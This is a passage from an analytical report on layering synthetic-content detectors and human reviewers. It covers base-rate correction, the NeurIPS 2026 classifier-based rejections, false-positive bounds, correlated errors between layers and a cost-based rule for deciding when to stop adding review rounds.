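The classifier makes the reviewers' flags far more reliable without changing the reviewers at all. In design (b), where they see every unmarked image, only 7% of their flags are correct. (Reviewers may also behave differently when few of the images they see are synthetic, which this calculation ignores.)

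A reviewer judged each of the 46,696 images in the last row authentic, but they are still almost three times as likely to be synthetic as a random upload, because the classifier had flagged them all before review. A platform shouldn't tell users that such an image has been "verified as real".

The effect is much stronger in design (a), where 75% of the flagged images that reviewers clear are synthetic. The platform should record which layers flagged or passed each image, because an image cleared by a reviewer can have a 6% or a 75% probability of being synthetic.

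### Estimating the base rate

#### Correcting a count of flags

To use any of this, a platform needs to know its base rate, and it can't simply count flags, because some are wrong and some synthetic items have none. The share of items that a layer flags is

*p* = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

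π = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the platform picks 10,000 uploads at random and its reviewers flag 1,120 of them, or 11.2%. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, the estimated base rate is (0.112 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.012 / 0.60, or 2%, so most of the 1,120 flags were false alarms.

The margin of error from sampling is about one percentage point either way, which is large for an estimate of 2%. An error in the assumed specificity can shift the estimate more. If the reviewers' true specificity were 0.89, the same 1,120 flags would imply a base rate of 0.3%, and if it were 0.91, they would imply 3.6%. If the layer flags fewer items than its false-positive rate predicts, the formula gives a negative base rate, and the data are compatible with no synthetic content.

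The provenance check is better suited to estimating the base rate because it raises few false alarms. It flags 0.998% of uploads, which again gives a base rate of (0.00998 − 0.001) / 0.449 = 2%. The main risk here is that the sensitivity figure is wrong. If the check caught 35% of synthetic images instead of 45%, the base rate would be 2.6%.

#### Published base rates

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more elaborate version of this correction to web pages. They ran two AI-text detectors on a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text, to help estimate false-positive rates, and text of known origin to help estimate sensitivity. They allowed the error rates to differ by language, type of site and length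 of text, and carried the uncertainty about those rates into the result.

In August 2026, an estimated 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, with an interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The correction may be imperfect, since the corrected figure for 2019 is still between 0.8% and 4.9% of pages, depending on how well connected the site was. However, the overall rise since then is far too large for an imperfect correction to explain.

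An average like this is a poor guide to any particular site, because the share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked. The average also goes out of date quickly, since it has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It covers all existing pages, but a platform screening uploads needs the share among new items, which may be quite different.

Most other published figures come from one detector, made by the company Pangram. Pangram ran it on the papers and peer reviews of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Four Pangram employees also co-wrote an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles that Visokay and colleagues cite, according to Requarth's *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (2026). *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) used the detector on financial analysts' reports.

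| Material | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---:|---|
| Web pages, August 2026 | 24% | Pages with AI-written or AI-edited text, corrected for errors |
| ICLR 2026 peer reviews | 21% | Reviews that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated |
| ICLR 2026 papers | 9% | Papers in which Pangram found more than half the text to be AI content |
| US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9% | Articles with any detected AI use |
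| Analyst reports, 2023–24 | 0.3% | Reports with any detected AI text |

These shares are hard to compare because they count different things. The analyst figure is also the most exposed to false positives. It comes from 105 flagged reports out of 32,516, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would account for about 33 of the flags, and a rate of 0.3% for nearly all of them.

The false-positive rate could plausibly be higher than Pangram's headline figures, because 67 of the 105 reports had mixed or mostly human text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on college essays written before ChatGPT. Both detectors very rarely labelled a whole essay as AI. When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels, Pangram's false-positive rate was much higher, and GPTZero's rose tenfold once they accepted low-confidence results too.

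The measured rate also depends on the detection method. The hidden instructions that ICML used in 2026 caught about 1% of peer reviews, while Pangram flagged 21% at ICLR. The two conferences had different rules, but a trap that catches only careless users will also give a much lower count than a classifier. Both numbers need to be corrected for what the method misses before they can serve as base rates.

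These figures are all for text. An image platform has to make its own estimates, if it can a separate one for each kind of upload, because a 2% average may combine a rate of 0.1% for family photographs with 20% for product advertisements.

### The NeurIPS 2026 position papers

In 2026 the NeurIPS conference rejected papers based on a classifier's flags, which makes it a good test of what conclusions such flags can support. The conference has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The track's rules required people to write the papers substantially themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. NeurIPS (2026) describes in a blog post how the track's chairs enforced these rules with the classifier Pangram.

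#### From scores to rejections

Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a score of 100% means that Pangram flagged every window, not that AI wrote every word.

Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100% on the detector, up from 8.2% the year before. The chairs found this surprisingly high and ran the detector on papers from other conferences for comparison. As a control, they included 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on the social effects of computing that took place before ChatGPT was released, and none reached 50%.

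The chairs then worried that a long window might get a flag because of a few AI-written sentences. Shorter windows locate AI text more precisely but give the detector less to go on. To measure the cost, they had ChatGPT write ten position papers and checked how many would exceed various scores:

| Window length | Score of 50% or more | 70% or more | 90% or more | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| About 50 words | 7 of 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
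| About 100 words | 10 of 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 250–350 words | 10 of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The researchers chose 100-word windows. The share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. In their own test of ten wholly AI-written papers, a 90% cut-off would have missed three, but with so few papers the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The chairs rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) with no ordinary right of appeal. Of these, 77 scored at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had an author with several solo papers in the track or another rejected submission. The other 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either declared that they used no AI or declared nothing.

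A further 123 submissions (12.7%) scored between 80% and 90% with no such additional evidence. Their authors had until 15 June to show that they had followed the rules. They had to supply an online version history identifying the paper before any use of AI, after the largest AI edits, and in its final form. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its work.

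#### What zero errors in 159 papers can show

As with the tests of provenance checks on unmarked images, zero false flags in a control group only puts a ceiling on the false-positive rate. At 95% confidence, the ceiling for *n* independent papers is the rate *q* that makes (1 − *q*)ⁿ equal to 5%, which is very nearly 3 / *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The earlier calculation used a stricter 2.5%.)

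For 159 papers, 3 / 159 is about 1.9%. The same rule applies to other tests with no errors:

- *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a "zero false positive rate" for Pangram and GPTZero after each correctly classified 200 human texts. The true rate could be as high as 1.5%.
- The research group Epoch AI found no false flags from either detector in 495 human passages, which allows up to 0.6%. But the passages came from only 99 authors, and if one writer's passages tend to get the same verdict, the limit is closer to 3%.
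- Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tried five image detectors on 15 real photographs related to the Iran war. Two made no mistakes, but 15 photographs can rule out only rates above about 18%. The other three wrongly flagged one, three and six of the photographs.

NeurIPS also relied on much larger audits, which it says put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%. In the developer's own tests, reported in *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the version the chairs used falsely flagged 0.02% of 62,971 pieces of English academic writing. It also falsely flagged one of 600 academic texts that had gone through Google Translate. That is a rate of 0.17%, but with so small a sample the true rate could be around 0.8%.

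Jabarian and Imas (2025) report an outside audit in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that covers 1,992 human passages from before 2020. They found no false flags on long passages and false-flag rates below 1% on short ones. They tested an earlier version of the detector, used the same passages to choose the best threshold for each genre, and included no academic papers.

For the NeurIPS track, the difference between a false-flag rate of 1.9% and one of 0.1% matters fairly little. Even if all 969 authors had followed the rules, there would be only about 18 false flags at 1.9% and about one at 0.1%, and the chairs acted against 301 papers. So if the question is whether AI wrote much of the text, at least 94% of the flags were probably right, because so many submissions contained AI text.

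When few of a conference's papers are AI-written, a small increase in the false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 papers are AI-written and the detector finds them all. A false-positive rate of 0.1% adds about one false flag, so 91% of flagged papers are AI-written (the PPV). A rate of 1.9% adds about 19 false flags, and the PPV falls to about 35%.

The comparison papers suggest that the true false-positive rate is well under 1.9%. Pangram gave a score of 100% to only 0.4% of 996 papers submitted to another NeurIPS track in 2025, so the false-positive rate would be 0.4% even if people wrote all 996. However, both this comparison and the FAccT control used the long windows, while the chairs made their decisions with 100-word windows, for which the post reports no control group.

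#### AI text and broken rules

It is harder to tell whether a correct flag shows that an author broke the rules. NeurIPS took ten 100-word passages from older papers and had GPT-5.5 edit them in various ways. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden edits and none of the permitted ones. But zero flags out of ten is compatible with Pangram flagging up to 26% of permitted edits.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less reassuring result for a slightly earlier version of Pangram. It flagged none of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After Gemini reworded those abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% of them. It flagged 80% of the reworded abstracts from 2023 to 2025. The researchers call this rewording a stand-in for permitted editing, which is debatable because they asked for a rewrite, not a grammar check. The rewording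 is close to the heavy copy-editing that NeurIPS classed as borderline.

Pangram also flagged 14.9% of the recent abstracts in their published form, with rates ranging from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Nobody knows how many of their authors had used AI, so the flags are not confirmed errors. They are still a reason to be cautious about applying a false-positive rate from technical papers to position papers, which are closer in style to the humanities.

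Watermarks have the same difficulty. In *Watermark in the Classroom*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated a teacher who allows AI grammar correction. A test designed to flag 5% of human essays flagged 4% of them, but 25.5% of the essays with permitted corrections. To fix this, they compare each new essay with past essays that had only permitted edits. If *m* of the *n* past essays have a watermark signal at least as strong as the new essay's, the teacher flags the new essay only when (1 + *m*) / (*n* + 1) is at most 5%.

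This limits false flags to 5% of rule-abiding essays as long as the new essay resembles the old ones, and the rate in the test was about 5%. But with *n* old essays, the smallest value the formula can give is 1 / (*n* + 1), so a conference that wanted a rate of 0.1% would need at least 999 papers with documented, permitted AI use.

In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, Jessica Hullman (2026) frames the problem with Bayes' rule. Suppose 40% of authors write their own papers, 40% let AI do the thinking and the writing, and 20% have their own ideas but let AI do the writing. A perfect detector of AI text flags the last two groups, so only 67% of the flagged papers (0.40 / 0.60) come from authors who let AI do the thinking.

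If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as accepting a bad one, a conference should reject only when that probability exceeds 2/3, which is exactly its value in this example. Hullman made up the shares to show which assumptions matter. If the last group is 25% and the first is 35%, the probability drops to 62%, and a flag alone does not justify rejection.

The chairs answer that their rule covered who wrote the text, whatever the source of the ideas. They argue that reviewers can't tell careful AI users from careless ones and shouldn't have to try. That is a reasonable defence of the rule, and by that reasoning Hullman's third group broke it too. It doesn't settle the cases near the boundary of copy-editing, where an appeal is most useful. Yet 79 papers in the same 80–90% range or above lost the chance to appeal partly because of what their authors had done elsewhere, and 22 lost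 it with scores that could be as low as 50%.

#### Passes and repeated tests

A low score is not strong evidence that an author followed the rules. Epoch AI tested the version of Pangram that NeurIPS used and found that it caught every passage that AI wrote from a simple prompt. When the researchers gave the AI five samples of an author's work to imitate, Pangram missed 10% of passages overall, 25% of the scientific ones and 48% of the scientific ones written by Gemini.

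Tools that disguise AI text may be even more effective. In Karr and colleagues' study, over 96% of the AI rewrites got past Pangram after one such tool, a "humanizer", disguised them. This result may not hold for every humanizer, because Jabarian and Imas found in 2025 that Pangram was robust to a different one, and Masrour and colleagues say the newer version of Pangram catches more disguised text. But among authors who used AI, those who tried to hide it are the most likely to pass.

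Even a tiny false-positive rate adds up when the same people are tested repeatedly. Requarth reports a calculation by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that, if Pangram's claimed rate of one in 10,000 is correct, a student who submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of work over a degree would have a 5–10% chance of at least one false accusation. Requarth first argued that detectors were suitable only for studying populations, but withdrew that claim after consulting independent researchers, who said Pangram was quite accurate on fully AI-generated text.

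A high PPV is compatible with Narayanan's figure. If AI wrote 5% of the work and the detector caught 90% of the AI-written work, about 99.8% of flags would be correct, but up to a tenth of honest students could still be falsely flagged. A university therefore needs an appeal process even if almost every flag is correct.

Pangram has since released a version that it claims has a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. By the rule of three, an independent tester would need to run about 73,000 human-written documents with no false flags to confirm that rate.

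NeurIPS does not seem to have published how many of the 123 authors appealed or how many succeeded. The number who succeeded would help to set a lower bound on how often a paper scoring 80–90% had followed the rules. It would be only a lower bound because an honest author who wrote offline and kept no drafts would have nothing to submit.

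## Allowing for layers that miss the same items

The calculations so far mostly assume that the layers err independently. But in design (b), where reviewers see every image that the provenance check passes, the synthetic images without readable marks may also look more like photographs. If so, reviewers will catch fewer than 70% of them, and the pipeline will miss more than the formula predicts.

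Epidemiologists call two layers conditionally dependent if, among the synthetic images alone or the authentic images alone, one layer's result helps predict the other's. Agreement across all images isn't enough to show this, because any two useful layers agree fairly often when both respond to whether an image is synthetic.

### The covariance correction

Suppose that reviewers catch 94.4% of the 9,000 synthetic images that the check flags but only 50% of the 11,000 that it passes. They still catch 70% overall, so the results of a test on a mixed sample would look normal. But design (b) relies on the reviewers for the 11,000, and they now miss 5,500 of those instead of 3,300, which lowers the pipeline's sensitivity from 83.5% to 72.5%.

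The covariance, cov, is the difference between the share of synthetic images that both layers miss and the share they would both miss if they erred independently:

P(both miss) = (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) + cov

Under independence, the two layers would both miss 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.165 of the synthetic images. Here they both miss 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275, so the covariance is 0.11. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an infection in sheep, gives the corrected sensitivity for each rule:

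Either-layer rule: Se = 1 − [(1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) + cov]

Confirmation rule: Se = Se₁ × Se₂ + cov

A positive covariance therefore lowers sensitivity under the either-layer rule and raises it by the same amount under the confirmation rule. The next table shows the effect on the three designs. The calculation for design (c) assumes that the classifier still catches 80% of the synthetic images without readable marks and that, among those images, its errors are independent of the reviewers' errors.

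| Design | Found if layers err independently | Found if cov = 0.11 |
|---|---:|---:|
| (a) Reviewers confirm the check's flags | 6,300 (31.5%) | 8,500 (42.5%) |
| (b) Reviewers see everything the check passes | 16,700 (83.5%) | 14,500 (72.5%) |
| (c) Classifier selects, reviewers confirm | 15,160 (75.8%) | 13,400 (67.0%) |

The check's and the reviewers' false alarms also have a covariance, which matters most for design (a). If the reviewers wrongly flagged every authentic image that the check wrongly flags, the design's false flags would rise from 98 to 980 a day. Photographs retouched with AI could increase this overlap, since they may both carry a mark and look artificial. In design (b), the same overlap would remove at most 882 of 98,882 false flags.

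*A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the covariance's upper limit as the smaller of the two sensitivities minus their product, which for the platform is 0.45 − 0.315 = 0.135. At that limit, reviewers catch everything the check catches, so the check adds nothing and the pipeline finds 70% of synthetic images. The covariance can also be negative, as it would be if reviewers caught every image the check missed, and the pipeline would then find 100%. The two separate sensitivities therefore show only that design (b) finds between 70% and 100% of synthetic images.

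To estimate how much a particular cause matters, suppose that a share *p* of synthetic images has some trait, such as heavy compression, which changes the two layers' sensitivities by *d*₁ and *d*₂. If the layers err independently among images with the trait, and also among those without it, then

cov = *p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*₁ × *d*₂

The covariance is a product of several fractions, so it is small when the effect on each layer is moderate. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports that the covariance is largest when a trait divides items into two groups and very strongly affects both tests. In its simulations, ignoring dependence usually caused little bias when the effects were moderate.

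### What medicine does about it

Medical researchers often assume that test results are independent even when they have reason to doubt it. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that the assumption simplifies the mathematics and that test manufacturers don't usually report dependence. In its COVID-19 example, a PCR test detects the virus, while an antibody test detects an immune response that can take weeks to develop, by which time the virus may be gone. So a person who tests positive on one may be less likely to test positive on the other.

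*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* also assumes independence in its main model of COVID-19 testing and relaxes the assumption in a supplement. It notes that when the tests are positively dependent, the second test is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first. Under an either-layer rule, those are the only people who need the second test.

Covariance is hard to estimate when nobody knows who is really ill. With two dependent tests in one population, there are seven unknowns and only three independent pieces of data, so researchers need outside information about at least four of the unknowns.

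A platform that has synthetic images of known origin can avoid this problem. It can run them through the provenance check, give reviewers only the ones that pass, and use the reviewers' sensitivity on those:

Se = Se₁ + (1 − Se₁) × (reviewers' Se on images the check passed)

With the figures above, this is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.725, and the platform doesn't need to calculate a covariance. But the test images must lack readable marks for the same reasons as real uploads. If the platform takes ordinary marked images and strips the marks at random, it will remove the dependence it is trying to measure.

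### More convincing images from people who avoid marks

People who avoid marks to deceive others may also work harder to make their images realistic, but no study seems to have compared how convincing marked and unmarked images are. Unmarked images could instead be less convincing if the small apps that add no marks produce cruder images than the large companies do.

There is good evidence that reviewers are much less likely to catch high-quality fakes. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people caught 71% of deepfake videos rated easy and 25% of those rated very difficult.

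This cause would probably have a moderate effect across the whole platform. A mark at creation raises the check's chance of flagging an image from about zero to 0.75, and 60% of synthetic images have one. If reviewers caught 80% of the images made with marks and 55% of the others, the covariance would be 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.045, and design (b) would find 79% of synthetic images. The reviewers' catch rates for the two groups would have to differ by about 61 percentage points for this cause alone to produce a covariance of 0.11, so the fall to 72.5% is a severe case.

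The loss could be much larger among deceptive images. In the earlier example, the check catches 150 of 1,000 such images a day. Design (b) would find 745 if reviewers caught 70% of the rest, but only about 360 if they caught 25%. More practice at spotting visual flaws may not help much when the images' makers have removed them, so a layer that doesn't depend on appearance, such as tracing the source, is more promising.

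### Compression that damages marks and visible clues

A file that passes through several apps can lose both its mark and its visible flaws. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) draws on cases that the human rights organisation WITNESS has helped to investigate. Heavy compression can hide the traces that detection tools look for, and some of the experts WITNESS consulted declined to analyse files of very low quality.

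In *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2023) showed people short videos of faces, half of them deepfakes. Participants caught 73.3% of the deepfakes when the videos were clear and 65.5% when the researchers had blurred and degraded them. Other studies have measured how well marks survive editing, but apparently none has measured the loss of both marks and human detection on the same files.

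The combined effect is probably small. Suppose half of the platform's synthetic images are heavily compressed, which lowers the check's sensitivity from 0.54 to 0.36 and the reviewers' by eight percentage points. The covariance is 0.25 × 0.18 × 0.08 = 0.0036, or 72 extra misses a day. If instead a quarter of the images lost every mark, the check read all the other marks, and reviewers did 20 percentage points worse on the damaged quarter, there would be 450 extra misses a day.

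A classifier and a reviewer can also have trouble with the same items. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, tested 200 people and 95 AI detectors. On one of their two video collections, people's accuracy rose from about 67% for the smallest faces to 87% for the largest, and the detectors' accuracy rose from 61% to 69%. If half the videos had small faces and half had large ones, and sensitivity changed as much as accuracy did, the covariance between people's and detectors' sensitivities would be only about 0.004.

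One remedy is for the platform to run its software on the file as uploaded, before its own compression, and show reviewers that version. This can't restore what the file lost before upload, and its benefit for a combined pipeline is untested. Adding reviewers is only a partial remedy. In Josephs and colleagues' experiment, the majority verdict was right for 84% of the clear videos and 72% of the degraded ones.

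### Reviewers who see a machine's verdict

If reviewers see the software's result and follow it, their errors can become dependent on the software's, even if the two would otherwise err independently. In design (c), reviewers receive 48,951 authentic images a day that the classifier has wrongly flagged, and they clear 44,056 of them. If seeing the classifier's result led them to flag a fifth of the images they would otherwise have cleared, they would catch 528 more synthetic images but wrongly flag 8,811 more authentic ones. The share of their flags that are correct would fall from 56% to 33%.

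#### Following good and bad advice

*Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), by Groh and colleagues, reports early experiments with 15,016 people and a leading detection model. The people and the model were about equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. People who saw the model's prediction were more accurate on average than people or the model alone, but a wrong prediction often made them less accurate.

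People can also ignore advice they should take. Josephs and colleagues cite a study in which people helped by a model with 90% accuracy were right only 63% of the time. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a similar result for lie detection, where people who saw the verdicts of a model with 90% accuracy were right 76% of the time.

A more persuasive display doesn't solve this problem. Josephs and colleagues used a model to exaggerate the flaws in deepfakes, making the faces visibly ripple and warp. People then caught about 95% of the deepfakes, and they accepted the model's suggestions more often than when they saw them as text. But in the detection test, the researchers distorted every deepfake and no real video. If a model sometimes distorted a real face by mistake, people would presumably find the distortion just as persuasive.

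#### Hiding the verdict

The best-tested remedy is to have people judge first, without seeing the AI's verdict. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods using 41,809 judgements from ten existing datasets, including Groh and colleagues' deepfake videos. In the first method, a person sees the AI's verdict and makes the final decision. In the second, a person and the AI judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's verdict either makes the decision. The second method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

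The difference came from how people settled disagreements with the AI. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, people who saw the AI's verdict switched to it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who saw the verdict kept their correct answer 80% of the time, whereas the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Separate judgement did better because the AI was right in most disagreements.

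That 47% also shows that hiding the verdict can't remove errors that people and machines share. Berger and colleagues' figures imply that people judging alone were wrong in about 27% of the cases the AI got right and about 43% of those it got wrong. The covariance between human and AI errors was about 0.03. Some of that covariance may come from pooling easy and hard tasks, and only 54 of the 3,220 cases were deepfake videos, but the figures are useful evidence that the dependence is real and moderate.

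Separate judgement also needs competent people. On the dataset where unaided people did barely better than chance, separate judgement did worse than some methods that showed people the AI's verdict with an explanation. Many of the untrained viewers in the deepfake studies described earlier also did barely better than chance.

The full method is a poor fit for design (c), because reviewers disagree with the classifier about 46,696 of the 57,751 images they see. Reviewing all of these a second time would bring the total to about 104,000 reviews a day, or 36 shifts. Hiding the classifier's score until reviewers have recorded a first judgement is much less work. However, if reviewers see only images that the classifier flagged, they already know its verdict, so the platform would have to mix in some images that the classifier passed.

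Radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial did well after seeing the AI's score first, which is a reason not to treat hiding the score as a universal rule. A platform with an accurate classifier could test both showing and hiding the score on images of known origin.

### Reviewers who rarely see a synthetic item

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the research on this effect to a 2005 paper by Wolfe and colleagues. Across many tasks since then, such as searching simulated baggage, making targets rarer has raised the miss rate from about 10% to 30–40%. The main reason is that people require stronger evidence before reporting a target, which also reduces false alarms.

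Synthetic images make up 1.1% of the reviewers' queue in design (b) and 15.2% in design (c), so reviewers who score 70% on a test where half the images are synthetic may do worse in either queue.

#### Tests with synthetic media

Josephs and colleagues found that when the share of deepfakes fell from 50% to 20%, the proportion that people caught fell from 73.3% to 54.8%. Their ability to tell deepfakes from real content did not change significantly, but they became more inclined to answer "real". A threshold shift of that size would lower the platform reviewers' sensitivity from 0.70 to about 0.51 and their false-positive rate from 10% to just under 4%. Rarity alone could therefore account for the 50% in the worked example, though it would also remove around 60,000 of design (b)'s false flags a day.

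*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* reports the opposite result. In one experiment, 1,006 people each judged 20 political speeches, of which four or 16 were fabricated. When only four were fabricated, participants were 5.8 percentage points better at recognising fabricated speeches and 7.2 points worse at recognising real ones than when 16 were.

Feedback is the most likely explanation for the conflict. Josephs and colleagues told people after each video whether they were right, while participants in the speech experiment learned the answers only at the end. Experiments with other images follow the same pattern. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, volunteers who judged pictures of skin lesions became more reluctant to report a rare target when they received feedback but not otherwise. One theory is that people who are repeatedly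 told that items are harmless come to expect harmless items, whereas people without feedback start to doubt their standard for what counts as a target and widen it.

Moderators rarely learn whether an image was really synthetic. *When experience does not promote expertise* makes a similar point about fake identity documents, where nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. So a platform can't assume that its reviewers will miss more synthetic images because those images are rare. Reviewers do get some feedback, and if most of it comes from users who successfully appeal against wrong flags, it could make them too reluctant to flag images. This effect is plausible but untested. Neither experiment with synthetic media used a base rate below 20%, so the effect at 1% is also unknown.

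#### Planting known items

Caruso and colleagues describe a remedy that Wolfe's group tested. The researchers inserted short blocks with common targets and feedback between longer blocks with rare targets and no feedback. Participants became more willing to report a target and stayed that way when targets became rare again.

A platform could do the same with images of known origin. Forty images at the start of a shift, half of them synthetic, would take about seven minutes at ten seconds each. By contrast, raising the whole queue in design (c) to 50% synthetic would require about 40,000 planted images a day. Nobody seems to have tested either version on people reviewing synthetic media. Because the blocks move the threshold, the platform should expect more false flags as well as fewer misses. The planted images can also help it measure what reviewers miss.

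### Unlabelled items that people take for authentic

Users form another layer when they report suspicious posts. If a platform labels the synthetic images it finds, users may trust the unlabelled ones more and report fewer of them. The user reports would then miss the same images as the software.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work which found that when only some items carry a credibility warning, the others gain credibility, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. In an experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), AI labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images but increased belief in false claims illustrated with human-made ones. The labels also made people more sceptical of true claims with labelled images.

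These experiments don't directly show what happens when a platform fails to label a synthetic image. The unlabelled images in the AI-label experiment were human-made, and it was the accompanying claim that people trusted more. People would probably trust an unlabelled synthetic image more too, since they can't see the difference, but nobody seems to have measured the effect on user reports.

Other research on labels has found weaker or inconsistent effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites some experiments in which a label lowered trust in the labelled item and others in which it made no significant difference. Most such studies can't show how labels affect reactions to unlabelled items, because they measure only reactions to labelled ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) notes that one earlier study of images used only misleading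 AI-generated pictures, so it could not test misinformation that used human-made ones.

Telling users that "no label" doesn't mean "authentic" is honest and easy, but the earlier finding suggests it won't remove the effect. A platform shouldn't rely on user reports to catch what its software misses, and it should send some unlabelled images to reviewers whether or not anyone has reported them. Hiding the provenance result from those reviewers until they make a first judgement should keep them from making the same inference, though the evidence for hiding verdicts is about AI predictions rather than missing marks.

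### Choosing layers that look at different things

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* argues that tests can reasonably be assumed independent only when they rest on different biology, such as a visual examination of tissue and a test for the microbe's DNA. The equivalent for synthetic content is to combine layers that use different evidence, such as marks, patterns in the pixels and where else an image has appeared.

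Adding more layers of one kind can achieve little. Postiglione and colleagues trained 32 detectors on three collections of deepfakes. The detectors had different designs but similar weaknesses. Combining them raised accuracy from an average of 61% to 87% on a standard benchmark, but only from 54% to 61% on home videos recorded with people's own devices, which differed from the training material.

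Asking the same person to look again has a similar drawback. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people judged videos, learned the correct answers and then judged the same videos again. The published rates imply that they repeated about half of their mistakes but misjudged only about a fifth of the videos they had first judged correctly.

People and detectors make a better pair. In Postiglione and colleagues' study, adding detectors to the combined group of people raised the result from 89% to 94% on the benchmark, but made no real difference on the home videos, where the people alone reached 93%. To help, an extra layer has to be reasonably accurate and miss different items from the other layers.

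Postiglione and colleagues also conclude, more strongly than their data allow, that human and AI errors are statistically independent. Their reason is that no video caused a confident mistake by both groups, but the combined detectors made only eight confident mistakes across both collections, all of them false alarms on real videos. Because the detectors had no confident misses, the test couldn't establish whether people and detectors confidently miss the same deepfakes. It also didn't include provenance marks.

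Tracing an image's source looks like the best complement to visual review, because how realistic an image looks doesn't affect where it was first posted. The Reddit discussions described earlier suggest that source checks are especially good at confirming that real images are real. But no one seems to have measured how often source checks and visual review miss the same synthetic items, and both may fail on a convincing new image with no earlier copy online. A platform could measure this by giving two groups of reviewers the same unmarked synthetic images, letting only one group search for sources, and counting how many of the other group's misses it catches.

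## Deciding when another layer is not worth adding

In design (c), where a classifier picks out unmarked images for people to review, the reviewers clear 2,640 synthetic images a day by mistake. A second reviewer could catch some of those, and a third could catch a few more. But each extra review also produces false flags, takes reviewers' time, and has fewer synthetic images left to find.

### The stopping rule

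A platform should add a layer only if

extra catches × *V* > extra false flags × *F* + extra reviews × *R*

Here *V* is the value of catching one more synthetic image, *F* is the harm from one more false flag, and *R* is the cost of one review. "Extra" means compared with the same pipeline without the new layer, so an image that another layer would have caught doesn't count.

Suppose that *V* is 20, *F* is 5 and *R* is 0.5. Only the ratios matter, and here one catch is worth four false flags or 40 reviews. If a reviewer costs $36 an hour and spends ten seconds on each image, a review costs 10 cents, so a catch is worth $4 and a false flag costs $1.

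The first round of review easily passes this test. Its 6,160 catches are worth 123,200 a day, more than the combined losses of 24,476 from its 4,895 false flags and 28,876 from its 57,751 reviews.

In a second round, a different reviewer checks every image the first one cleared, and the platform acts on a flag from either. If reviewers err independently, each new one catches 70% of the remaining synthetic images and wrongly flags 10% of the authentic ones.

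| Round | Images reviewed | Share synthetic | Extra catches | Reviews per catch | False flags per catch | Daily gain or loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 57,751 | 15.2% | 6,160 | 9 | 0.8 | +69,849 |
| Second | 46,696 | 5.7% | 1,848 | 25 | 2.4 | −8,416 |
| Third | 40,442 | 2.0% | 554 | 73 | 7.2 | −28,958 |

By the third round, the share of synthetic images in the queue is no higher than among ordinary uploads.

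Averaging over all rounds hides these losses. Three rounds together catch 8,562 images at about 17 reviews each and still produce a surplus of 32,475 a day. A manager who asked only whether human review was worthwhile overall would keep all three rounds, although dropping the last two would more than double the surplus. The total surplus doesn't fall to zero until the fourth round.

The second round would probably do worse than the table suggests, because reviewers tend to miss the same images. If the second reviewer caught only 30% of what the first missed, the round would add 792 catches, with 59 reviews and 5.6 false flags for each one, and would lose 29,536 a day.
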